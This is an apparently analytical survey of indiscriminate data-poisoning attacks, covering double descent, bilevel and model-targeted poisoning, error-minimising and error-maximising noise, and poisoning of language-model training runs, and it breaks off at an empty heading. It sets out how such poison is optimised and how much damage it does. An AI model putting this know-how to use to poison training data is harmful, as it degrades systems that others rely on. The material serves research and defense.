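Test loss can also depend sharply on model size. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) trained two-layer networks with random, fixed first layers on 10,000 MNIST digits. Test loss followed a pattern called double descent. It fell as the number of features grew, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the network could just fit the data but had no predictive ability. With still more features, test loss fell again, below its earlier minimum.

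Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived an exact formula for linear regression with *p* uncorrelated features of equal variance and *n* training points. Writing γ for *p*/*n*, the label noise adds the following to the test loss when *n* and *p* are large:

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\ \text{ if } \gamma<1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{1}{\gamma-1}\ \text{ if } \gamma>1.$$

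The table applies this with σ² = 1. The training losses come from the standard least-squares result, which gives σ²(1 − γ) below the threshold and zero above it.

| Features per training point, γ | Training loss | Test loss added by noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 |
| 1.01 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.11 |

Between γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, training loss falls by a factor of 50 while the added test loss rises by a factor of 99. Above the threshold, training loss stays at zero while the harm from noise shrinks again. (The model also loses part of the true signal there, which adds a separate term that grows with γ.)

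Noise is most harmful near the threshold because the model has only just enough freedom to fit it. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) explain that effectively only one model then fits the data, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels can ruin its predictions everywhere. A larger model can fit the data exactly in many ways, and training can find one that fits the noise with smaller weights. In Belkin and colleagues' one-dimensional example with ten data points, fitting the points required weights with a norm of about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000.

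In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, test error levelled off near the threshold when the labels were clean, but peaked there when some were wrong. On CIFAR-100, it peaked even with clean labels. They argue that the peak comes from a mismatch between the data and what the model can easily represent, rather than from randomness itself. Poison with consistently wrong labels could therefore have a similar effect.

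Poison can also move the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues define a training procedure's effective complexity as the largest number of examples on which it can reach almost zero training error. That number depends on the model, the labels and the length of training. Noisy labels push the peak in test error towards larger models, so a network that could easily fit the clean data might only just fit the poisoned data.

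Adding even correctly collected data can raise test loss while training loss stays low. For a linear model with 1,050 features and 1,000 training points, Hastie and colleagues' formula gives an added test loss of 20σ². With 30 more points from the same source, this rises to about 52σ² because the model is closer to the interpolation threshold. Training loss is zero in both cases. Nakkiran and colleagues observed the same effect in translation models, some of which did worse with 4.5 times as much data.

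Test error can follow the same pattern over the course of training. With 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, the test error of a large ResNet18 fell, rose as training error approached zero, and then fell again. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that this epoch-wise double descent disappears without label noise. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) summarises a theoretical explanation for linear models, in which the effect comes from noise combined with differences in how quickly the model learns each feature.

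Double descent is well understood in simple models. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to about three decades before Belkin and colleagues' paper and argues that the same explanation applies to linear models and neural networks. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the interpolation threshold as a transition point where models become unusually sensitive to noise and changes in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better.

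The peak can also often be avoided. In Hastie and colleagues' model with uncorrelated features, a well-chosen ridge penalty beats the smallest-norm fit at every value of γ. Stopping training early usually removes the peak in neural networks, though Nakkiran and colleagues found an exception on CIFAR-100. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that such measures may be why double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

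### Test loss and test error

Test loss can rise even as a model makes fewer mistakes on the test set. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its test loss rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%.

Cross-entropy, or logarithmic loss, explains why test loss can rise while training loss is low. A prediction counts as correct once the right class has the highest probability, but the loss keeps falling until that probability reaches 1. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) points out that training can continue to lower the loss after training error reaches zero, by enlarging the weights and making every prediction more confident. The network also becomes more confident in its wrong answers on new data, which raises the test loss.

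In a hypothetical example, a network labels 71 of 100 test images correctly. It gives the true label a probability of 0.8 on each of those images and 0.1 on each of the other 29. After more training, it labels 73 correctly, and the true label's probability is 0.99 on those images but only 0.001 on the 27 it gets wrong. The average test loss rises from 0.83 to 1.87 even though the network makes two fewer mistakes.

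An attack can therefore raise test loss without causing more classification errors. If it only makes the model overconfident, the victim may be able to undo much of the rise with temperature scaling, which divides all the model's scores by a single number. Guo and colleagues found this surprisingly effective. Temperature scaling does not change which label has the highest score, so it cannot repair an attack that changes the model's predicted labels. If the attacker wants to cause classification errors, then held-out loss, the attacker's objective in the two-level problem, is also a proxy.

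The choice of loss can change the type of overfitting. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) cites a 2023 result about two-layer networks with one input that fit noisy data with the smallest possible norm. These networks' overfitting is tempered under absolute loss and catastrophic under squared loss. A few very large errors can make the average squared error grow without limit while the average absolute error stays finite.

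### Overfitting in adversarial training

In adversarial training, a developer tries to make a classifier resistant to small malicious changes in its inputs. At each step, an algorithm alters the training images to raise the current model's loss, and the model then learns from the altered images. Robust loss and robust error are the loss and error on images altered in this way.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that continued training substantially reduced the robust training loss but raised the robust test loss. Robust test error also rose, so overconfidence alone cannot explain the higher test loss. The table gives their figures for attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

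| Dataset | Lowest robust test error during training | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the best result came shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor larger networks prevented the later decline. Keeping the best earlier version of the model matched the gains from almost all the more elaborate methods that other researchers had proposed.

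In this experiment, the developer creates new altered images at each training step to strengthen the model, whereas a poisoning attacker fixes the perturbations before training starts. The result still shows that a model can overfit badly on a harder task even when the same architecture generalises well on ordinary images.

A faster form of adversarial training that alters each image in a single step can fail more abruptly. Researchers call this failure "catastrophic overfitting", but it is unrelated to Mallinar and colleagues' category of the same name. According to *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the model loses its robustness while its training objective gets no worse and its accuracy on unaltered images improves.

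### Early stopping and strong regularisation

Training loss and test loss often fall together at first. Mallinar and colleagues trained a network to predict a constant 1 from labels with random noise of variance 1, so no predictor could have an expected squared error below 1. Both losses fell until the training loss reached about 1, after which the training loss kept falling and the test loss rose.

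The turning point occurs because the model starts to fit noise in its training sample. Test loss can never be lower than the Bayes risk, so a model whose training loss is below the Bayes risk must have fitted some of that noise, and its generalisation gap is at least the Bayes risk minus the training loss. Nobody knows the Bayes risk of a real dataset, so developers decide when to stop training by checking held-out data.

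Mallinar and colleagues trained networks to tell zeros from ones in photographs of house numbers, with some of the training labels flipped. With early stopping, the test error approached zero as the dataset grew, even when many labels were wrong. Networks trained to fit the training data perfectly kept a test error roughly in line with the share of wrong labels.

Stopping early brings clean loss closer to test loss, but combined training loss remains a poor measure of harm because the wrong labels the model has not fitted still inflate it. A victim who can choose the stopping point using trustworthy held-out data has already measured held-out loss, so does not need a proxy.

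Regularisation can similarly keep training loss informative, but only if it is strong enough to prevent a perfect fit. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, AlexNet could no longer fit random labels once they added a penalty on large weights, so its training loss stayed high. The same kind of penalty did not stop Inception from fitting random labels. On ImageNet, Inception still reached about 90% training accuracy on them with its regularisation switched on.

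### Language models trained in a single pass

When a model sees each example only once, its training loss estimates its loss on fresh data. The training software computes the loss on each batch before using that batch to update the model, so the batch is still new to the model. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that most language-model pretraining assumes a single pass over a large collection of web text.

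If the training data contain poison, however, the batch is a sample of the poisoned mixture. Suppose there are ε poisoned examples for each clean one, in random order. Let *T* be the current model's test loss and *P* its average loss on poison it has not yet seen. A short calculation, not taken from any source, gives

$$\text{expected running loss} = \frac{T + \varepsilon P}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

This resembles the formula for combined training loss, but with test loss in place of clean loss. Since *P* cannot be negative, test loss is at most 1 + ε times the expected running loss. With 3% poison, test loss can therefore exceed the expected running loss by at most 3%. This bound holds even for a very large model and doesn't rely on uniform convergence.

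The running loss still does not rank models reliably. Suppose a model trained on clean text has a test loss of 3.00. Adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data raises the test loss to 3.04, but the poisoned text is repetitive and has a loss of only 1.00. The running loss is then about 2.98, so the developer sees a slight improvement although the model has become worse on clean text.

The calculation also assumes that the clean examples in a batch are new. Web collections contain duplicates, and an attacker who knows the clean data could include copies of it in the poison. Either way, the model would have learned some clean examples before the software first scored them. The running loss also describes the model at each step, so an average over many batches lags behind the current model.

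### Repeated passes

Once a model starts a second pass, the loss on each batch is no longer an estimate of loss on new data. Several recent experiments have measured how far the two can diverge when text is scarce:

- In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), models trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text reached their lowest validation loss (the loss on held-out text) within about five epochs. For the larger model, with 336 million parameters, it then rose from 4.89 to 7.61 by epoch 32. The typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by a factor of about 15.
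- In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), validation loss was lowest at epoch 16 and rose steadily until training ended at epoch 100.
- *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found the lowest validation loss after roughly 9 to 14 epochs across several dataset sizes, while training loss continued to fall. Larger models reached their lowest point earlier.

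Repeating the training data a few times can be harmless. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), every validation loss was still falling after four passes over the data. With 128 passes, models trained mostly to predict the next token overfitted, while those trained mostly to fill in masked text overfitted less. Masked training may only delay overfitting. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports 24,000 runs with models trained this way, and validation loss eventually rose for every combination of model size and amount of data.

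Making the model larger does not reliably help either. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens and found that one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after tuning the training settings. None of these results shows a second descent like the one in image classifiers with noisy labels. However, they measure validation loss, so some of the rise may come from overconfidence rather than worse choices of the next token.

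Fine-tuning, or training an existing language model further on a smaller dataset, often involves several passes over the data. During the first pass, the running loss is a fair estimate of loss on the fine-tuning mixture, but from the second pass onwards it is measured on examples the model has already trained on, including the poison. The epoch counts above may not apply to fine-tuning, because a pretrained model may fit a small dataset much sooner.

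## Experiments that compare training loss with held-out loss

The most direct test of the proxy is to run the same attack twice, once to maximise the victim's training loss and once to maximise its loss on held-out data. Lu and colleagues did this on MNIST, and only the held-out version did noticeable damage. The reason is less clear, because the training-loss version failed even against logistic regression, which is unlikely to have fitted all its training data.

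### One attack with two objectives

Lu and colleagues used 42,000 of the MNIST training images as the victim's clean data and the other 18,000 as the attacker's held-out data. The attacker added 1,260 poisoned images, equal to 3% of the clean data. A separate neural network, the generator, produced the poisoned images by altering existing training images without changing their labels. Lu and colleagues adjusted the generator to raise the chosen loss while a copy of the victim continued to train. Finally, they trained a new victim from scratch on the clean and poisoned images and tested it on 10,000 other images.

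| Victim | Accuracy without poison | Drop when maximising held-out loss | Drop when maximising training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.79 points | 0.02 points |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 1.50 points | −0.03 points |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 1.11 points | −0.42 points |

A negative drop means accuracy rose. The differences are small in absolute terms. On 10,000 test images, the held-out version caused between 111 and 279 extra mistakes. The training-loss version had almost no effect, with two more mistakes for logistic regression and three fewer for the three-layer network.

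The convolutional network's gain is harder to dismiss, because its mistakes fell from 87 to 45. Lu and colleagues mention that accuracy sometimes rose but don't explain it. The poison may have worked as extra training data. The generator searched for images on which the victim's loss was high, and these kept their original labels, so training on them may have helped. The gain could also be due to variation between training runs. Lu and colleagues give the spread over three runs for the held-out version (at most 0.07 points) but not for the training-loss version.

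### Possible reasons for the failure

Overparameterisation cannot easily explain the result for logistic regression. The model has 7,850 parameters for 42,000 images and mislabels nearly 8% of test digits, so it almost certainly had a nonzero training loss that an attacker could raise.

Attacks that maximise training loss can also succeed against this model. In the same paper, the min-max attack of Steinhardt and colleagues lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 2.55 points, nearly as much as the held-out attack. The min-max attack can set the labels of its poisoned points, whereas the generator had to keep the original ones. It also builds those points one at a time and uses different code. Any of these differences could explain the gap between its 2.55 points and the generator's 0.02.

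The min-max attack also failed on the two networks, with reported accuracies of 98.07% and 99.55%. These are identical to the accuracies reported for the generator attack with the training-loss objective. Two different attacks would be very unlikely to agree to two decimal places on both networks, so the figures probably come from the same runs and should count as one result.

Other design choices mattered about as much as the objective, because a suitable objective is not enough without a good search. Before the attack, Lu and colleagues trained the generator to reproduce clean images. Without this step, the held-out version's damage to logistic regression fell from 2.79 points to 0.26. The damage was only 0.05 points if the copy of the victim stayed fixed while the generator learned. The back-gradient attack, which also maximises held-out loss, did 0.37 points of damage to the three-layer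 network and 0.09 to the convolutional network.

An attacker who maximises training loss instead of held-out loss can ignore how the victim's parameters will respond to the poison, so the generator only raises the current model's loss on its images. If these images keep their original labels, training on them does not necessarily make the victim's model generalise worse.

Lu and colleagues report accuracies for this comparison but no training losses. It is therefore unclear whether the attack raised training loss without hurting test accuracy, which would mean the proxy failed, or whether the search failed to raise training loss much at all.

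Attacks that lower training loss did not work well under injection either. On CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues added 3% poisoned images, altered with error-minimising noise. Accuracy fell by 0.44 points for a convolutional network and 0.19 for the deeper ResNet-18. The attack on held-out loss lowered the same networks' accuracy by 4.29 and 5.54 points.

### Clean training data in place of test data

The argument for the proxy has two steps. The first replaces test loss with loss on the clean training data, and the second adds the loss on the poisoned data. Koh and colleagues tested something close to the first step alone. Their attackers normally knew the exact emails the victim model would be tested on, but in a further experiment on the Enron spam data, the attackers had only the clean training emails and used those instead.

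They compared three attacks on a linear support vector machine. The influence attack repeatedly estimates how moving each poisoned point would change the retrained model, then moves the points along the gradient of test loss. The KKT attack, named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for an optimum, first chooses a harmful model and then searches for poisoned points that would make training produce that model. The improved min-max attack also starts from a harmful model.

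| Attack | Test error, test emails known | Test error, only training emails known | Share of the increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | 52% |
| KKT | 22.6% | 16.5% | 69% |
| Improved min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 77% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, using the clean test error of about 3%. Every attack lost some strength but still raised the error to more than three times its clean level. For this regularised linear model, clean training data were a usable substitute for held-out data.

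Koh and colleagues conclude that the influence attack overfitted most to the test emails because it optimises the loss on them directly, while the other two attacks use the test set mainly to choose a harmful model. The drop in the table therefore has two possible sources. The first is that an attacker who knows the test emails can exploit quirks that new emails would not share. The second is that an attacker who uses the training emails measures harm on data that the victim is also trying to fit. Only the second is a weakness of clean loss as a proxy, and these figures do not show how much each source contributes.

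The experiment also shows why attackers of linear models might prefer an approximate objective. Even with the test emails available, the influence attack did less damage than the other two. It took 286 minutes to reach 17% error, while the KKT attack took 27 seconds. The improved min-max attack reached 23.0% error after 28 minutes. Lu and colleagues found the opposite ordering on neural networks, where the improved min-max attack raised error by at most 0.22 points. They point out that this attack relies on convexity and on a suitable harmful model, which is hard to obtain by flipping labels because neural networks resist label noise so well.

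### Held-out loss in regression

Researchers also use the held-out objective for regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (Solla and Royset, 2026) takes this objective from a 2018 paper by Matthew Jagielski and colleagues. The attacker in the 2018 paper fabricates poisoned points, while Solla and Royset's attacker changes the target values of real training points, with a limit on the total squared change.

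An invented example shows how poor a proxy training loss can be in this second setting. A victim fits a constant by least squares to two target values, 1 and −1, and so predicts 0. New values have mean 0 and variance 1, so the test loss is 1. The attacker may change the two training values as long as the squares of the changes add up to at most 2.

| Altered values | Prediction | Sum of squared training errors | Test loss |
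|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 (no attack) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and −2 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Pushing the values apart gives the highest possible training loss but does no harm, while moving them in the same direction does the most harm and leaves the training loss unchanged. Similarly, in any unpenalised least-squares regression, some changes to the target values affect only the training errors, and others affect only the fitted model. With 100 points and 50 independent features, there are 50 independent directions of change of each kind. If the same 100 points have 100 independent features, the model can fit any target values, so training loss is always zero.

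Clean loss, measured against the original values, would have been a better guide in this example because it stays at 2 for the harmless change and rises to 4 for the harmful one.

Solla and Royset tested their attack on simulated data with 50 features, 100 training points and 100 validation points. The victim used an elastic net, a linear regression with penalties on the absolute and squared values of the coefficients. The attack raised the average validation error from 8.48 to between 16.0 and 17.0, depending on the version of the algorithm. Random search over 2,000 permitted changes raised it only to 11.3.

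On separate test data, the error after the attack was between 12.7 and 13.4. Solla and Royset give no test error for the clean model, but it should be close to 8.5, because that model had seen neither the validation nor the test data. If so, a little under 60% of the damage carried over to new data. The attacker had partly overfitted to the validation set, as the influence attack had to the test emails. Held-out loss on a small sample is therefore also a proxy for generalisation, though a much better one here than training loss.

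### Better solutions to the two-level problem

Recent work on two-level optimisation has kept the held-out objective and improved how attackers search for poison. The main difficulty is still the matrix of second derivatives, which Lu and colleagues avoided inverting directly by using conjugate gradients, an iterative method.

*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) replaces those steps with an approximation called KFAC, which treats each layer separately and represents the layer's matrix as a product of two much smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has a trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have a million each.

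They added KFAC to Lu and colleagues' attack and kept the poison at 3%.

| Victim and data | Drop with original solver | Drop with KFAC | Attack time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.78 points | 5.40 points | 0.7 to 0.4 hours |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 1.48 points | 3.99 points | 7.3 to 3.2 hours |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 2.04 points | 3.44 points | 21.5 to 6.2 hours |

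A better solver nearly doubled the damage to logistic regression and more than doubled it for the fully connected network, so the original attack's poison was well short of the worst possible. Lu and colleagues' results had already hinted at this, because poison made for the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, more than poison made for logistic regression itself. The CIFAR-10 figures are harder to compare across papers, because Lu and colleagues reported a drop of 4.29 points for a convolutional network with higher clean accuracy.

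The same improvement would probably do little for an attacker who maximises training loss, because that attack doesn't need the matrix. The gap between the two objectives in the 2022 experiment may therefore understate how effective an attack that maximises held-out loss can be, although a different kind of search could still improve the attack that maximises training loss.

Older approximations are less reliable for large models. Liao and colleagues tested several approximations of the matrix's inverse in a linear regression with 100 data points. Ten steps of conjugate gradients had a relative error of about 0.0006 with 10 parameters and 0.078 with 500. KFAC's error was about 0.008 in both cases. The test favours KFAC, which is exact for linear regression apart from sampling error, but it shows the difficulty with overparameterised models. When a model has more parameters than data points,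 some changes to the parameters leave the training loss unchanged, so the matrix has no inverse.

The exact formula for the victim's response assumes that the minimum is isolated, but an overparameterised model usually has a continuum of exact fits. Liao and colleagues handle this by adding a small positive number to the diagonal of the matrix that the formula inverts, so that an inverse exists. Even the best current solvers therefore follow an approximate gradient and are not guaranteed to find the worst attack.

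Training-loss objectives do much better when the attacker can perturb every image, as in Lu and colleagues' whole-set experiment. In the same setting, Liao and colleagues found that error-minimising noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 32.71%, compared with 42.33% for their held-out attack. It also took less than half an hour, while the held-out attack took 3.8 hours.

### Attacks aimed at a chosen model

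An attacker can also pick a harmful set of parameters first and then look for poison that leads training to it, as in the KKT attack. This avoids maximising any loss over the poison. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) extend the idea to neural networks in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* and work out how much poison a given set of target parameters requires.

Training can settle at a set of parameters *w* only if the gradient of the combined loss is zero there. If *g*<sub>c</sub> is the average gradient over the clean points and *g*<sub>p</sub> the average over the poison, both measured at *w*, then

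$$g_c + \varepsilon\, g_p = 0.$$

The poison must exactly cancel the pull of the clean data. For some losses, there is a limit to how hard each poisoned point can pull. In logistic regression with two classes, let *t* be the target model's score in favour of a point's label. The product of *w* and the gradient for that point is −*t*/(1 + *e*<sup>*t*</sup>), which is never below about −0.278. Taking the product of the equation with *w* therefore gives

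$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{w \cdot g_c}{0.278}.$$

If the right-hand side is negative, this condition sets no minimum. Squared loss has no such limit.

The limit on ε is higher when the target model is more confidently wrong. In an invented example, a target model that gives every clean point a score of −1 requires an ε of at least 2.6, or 2.6 poisoned points for every clean one. If the scores are all −0.1, the model still mislabels every point, but the minimum ε falls to 0.19.

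If the target model labels every clean training point correctly, all the scores are positive and the product of *w* and *g*<sub>c</sub> is negative. Lu and colleagues prove that, for linear models with no restriction on the poisoned inputs, any positive poison fraction can then be enough to produce the target model. An overparameterised model may have many such targets that do badly on new data. The clean points do not prevent an attacker from reaching these targets, and the loss on those points would not reveal the poor generalisation.

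For neural networks, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it considers only the last layer. The thresholds reported for the experiments use the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues found more informative in practice. For ten classes, the proven minimum is about a quarter of the reported threshold.

Targets were chosen by directly altering the parameters of a trained model. This showed that the 2022 attack did little damage for how far it moved the victim model's parameters. In the three-layer network, the attack changed the parameters by 55% of their original size and lowered accuracy by 1.50 points, whereas directly changing them by 50% in a more harmful direction lowered it by 20.03 points.

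The table compares accuracy drops at 3% poison. Both attacks left the labels unchanged. The last column is for poison whose pixel values stayed within the range of the clean data, a restriction that Lu and colleagues tested on MNIST.

| Victim and data | Target model | 2022 attack | Parameter-targeted attack | Parameter-targeted, pixels in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.87 | 2.79 | about 23 | 11.28 |
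| Three-layer network, MNIST | 20.03 | 1.50 | 6.10 | 3.25 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.78 | 1.11 | 9.55 | 5.87 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 5.54 | 13.73 | – |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.77 | 4.42 | 13.22 | – |

According to the thresholds, reaching these targets exactly would take between 0.98 and 2.48 poisoned points for each clean one. With that much poison, the attack came close to each target's accuracy. But 3% poison did a large part of the damage in several cases, so an attack below the threshold can still do serious harm even though it can't produce the exact target model.

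Keeping the pixels in range roughly halved the damage on MNIST, so the unrestricted figures exaggerate what an attacker could do with valid images. Logistic regression still lost 11.28 points to in-range poison with unchanged labels, but it lost only 0.02 to the 2022 training-loss attack. That attack failed to find much more harmful poison that was available under a similar rule, so the rule against changing labels cannot by itself explain its small effect.

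### Allowing for different training outcomes

The two-level objective usually treats the victim's training as if it had one predictable result. But a deep network's final parameters can vary with its random initialisation, architecture and training details, and poison designed for one outcome may have little effect on another.

In *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) try to make the damage depend less on the exact parameters that training produces. Their attack searches near the trained model's parameters for the model on which the poison works least well, then improves the poison against that model. Sharpness is a measure of how quickly a loss rises when the parameters change slightly. The method changes how an attacker evaluates an objective, and it can be combined with several objectives.

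In targeted attacks on a single chosen image, the method raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 72.9% to 80.1% with 1% of the training images altered. The attacker's objective in these attacks is the loss on the chosen image, which is not in the training set.

The availability results are less relevant to injection. He et al. consider it hard to lower a deep network's overall accuracy with a small fraction of poison, so they perturbed at least half of the training images. They also built on attacks that use error-minimising or error-maximising noise rather than held-out loss. When error-minimising noise perturbed every CIFAR-10 image, the method lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 21.2% to 10.9%. When error-maximising noise perturbed half the images, it lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 90.1%, compared with 94.8% on clean data. Allowing for different outcomes made the attacks stronger, but a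 large clean portion of the dataset still protected the model.

### An experiment that varies only model size

None of these experiments isolates the effect of overparameterisation. Lu and colleagues' 2022 comparison comes closest, but its three victim models differ in architecture as well as size, and it reports only their accuracy. A more informative experiment would widen one architecture step by step, from too small to fit the training data to much larger than necessary. The dataset, poison fraction, permitted changes and search method would stay the same.

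At each width, the experimenter would run the attack once with each objective, retrain the victim model from several random starts, and record clean loss, poison loss and test loss separately. The experimenter would also train a victim without poison at each width, because test loss can peak near the interpolation threshold even without poisoning.

If overparameterisation causes the proxy to fail, attacks using the two objectives should do similar harm at small widths, and the harm should diverge as the victim model becomes wide enough to fit all its training data. The separate losses would help identify other causes. The following predictions come from the earlier arguments, not from any experiment.

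| Reason for a harmless training-loss attack | Clean loss | Poison loss |
|---|---|---|
| The search did not find poison that raises training loss | Close to its value without poison | Not unusually high |
| The victim left the poison unfitted | Close to its value without poison | High |
| The victim could fit any permitted poison | Near zero | Near zero |

At large widths, a poor search could look the same as a victim that fits everything. To tell them apart, the experimenter could train the victim on other permitted poison, such as the set found by the held-out attack. If that set gives a higher combined training loss than the one found by the training-loss search, the search was poor.

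A good starting point would be the two-layer networks that Belkin and colleagues used to demonstrate double descent. Only the last layer is trained, so with squared loss the experimenter can calculate the victim's best fit exactly at every width. The experimenter also knows the interpolation threshold in advance.

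## Poisons that lower training loss and still ruin test accuracy

An attacker who can alter every training image can leave the victim with almost perfect training accuracy and a test accuracy near or below chance. The attacker is usually a data owner, and the victim is anyone who trains on the data without permission. Researchers have made such poisons both by lowering a training loss and by raising one. These opposite objectives can't both be good guides to the damage, which is a problem for using training loss as a proxy for generalisation.

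### Error-minimising noise

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, set out to make photographs useless for training without visibly changing them. They look for a small change δ<sub>*i*</sub> to each image that makes it as easy as possible for a network to classify:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le 8/255}\; \ell(\theta;\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i).$$

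The noise may change each brightness value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people generally do not notice. The outer minimisation trains a network to lower its loss, and the inner one adjusts the noise to lower the same loss. The algorithm alternates between them until the network makes few errors on the altered images. Huang and colleagues train the network only briefly each time. With more training, it could presumably lower the loss by learning what the images show, which would leave little loss for the noise to remove.

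A ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images labelled 19.93% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.77% after clean training. When all the images in a class shared one noise pattern, accuracy was 16.42%. Accuracy was also low for three other architectures that were not used to generate the noise, at between 18.89% and 29.00% when each image had its own noise.

Huang and colleagues explain this in two ways. An image whose loss is already near zero may give a network nothing to learn, or the network may learn to connect the label with the noise instead of the content. The second explanation is more convincing because a new victim network starts with random parameters. Its loss is high at first, even on the altered images, so it has to learn something to reduce it.

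### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the data the model is later used on. In a standard example, a network recognises cows by the grass behind them.

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether the noise could act as a shortcut. They trained a linear classifier on the noise patterns alone, giving each pattern its image's label. The classifier fitted 100% of the error-minimising patterns and between 91.5% and 100% of the patterns from three other attacks, compared with 49.9% of the original CIFAR-10 images.

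Cover's result on linear classifiers suggests this was no coincidence. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a linear classifier can typically separate two randomly labelled groups only if they contain fewer than about 6,144 images in total, but any two CIFAR-10 classes contain 10,000. The noise must therefore have carried information about the labels, even though each image had a different pattern. Huang and colleagues had thought that such noise had no explicit correlation with the label.

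Linear separability could still have been a by-product of attacks that worked for some other reason. To test this, Yu and colleagues made artificial noise by drawing random patterns clustered around a different point for each class, without using a network or optimising a loss. This noise was as powerful as the existing attacks. Generating it for ImageNet took seconds, while recent attacks had taken dozens of hours.

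A shortcut does not have to be linear, though, as long as the victim's architecture can learn it easily. Autoregressive noise generates each value from its neighbours, using a different rule for each class. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) reports that a linear classifier fitted 48.75% of images with this noise and 48.04% of clean ones, so the noise barely helped it. Yet a ResNet-50 trained on the noisy images reached a test accuracy of only 57.95%, about the same as with one of the linearly separable attacks. A convolutional network can probably detect such a rule easily because it is built to compare neighbouring pixels.

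### Error-maximising noise

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did the reverse. They trained a network on clean data, froze its parameters θ<sub>c</sub>, and looked for changes that made its loss on the training images as high as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le 8/255}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_c;\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i).$$

Fowl and colleagues made adversarial examples in the usual way, adding small changes to images to fool a trained model. They then trained a new victim model on the altered images with their original labels. Its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 90.52%, so the damage depended on the direction of the changes.

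The victim model labelled 99.99% of the altered training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the unaltered versions of the same images. Its accuracy on the unaltered images was almost the same as its accuracy on test data.

The victim never trains on the clean images, so training loss does not bound clean loss, and the argument for the proxy fails at its second step. Clean loss can still serve as a proxy for test loss.

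A victim that does worse than guessing must have learned something systematic. Fowl and colleagues argue that the noise carries real features of the wrong class. If the noise makes the frozen network classify a dog as a cat, the victim learns to label cat features "dog" and later labels clean cats as dogs. They tested this by pushing every image in a class towards the same wrong class, and the victim's mistakes on clean images followed the same pairs of classes.

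They also trained a victim on the altered images, relabelled with the frozen network's wrong predictions. Accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. In another test, they removed every image of a cat from the relabelled training set. The new network could still recognise cats in unaltered images, even though it had trained only on images of other animals and objects with cat features added.

Relabelling might have helped only by transferring the frozen network's decision boundaries to the victim. To test this, Fowl and colleagues trained a victim on photographs of house numbers labelled by the frozen network. It reached 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above chance but far below the 75.69% reached with relabelled poisons. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the features in the altered images. Relabelling is no use as a defence, because the victim would need a network trained on the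 clean data.

### Why the victim can fit the noise

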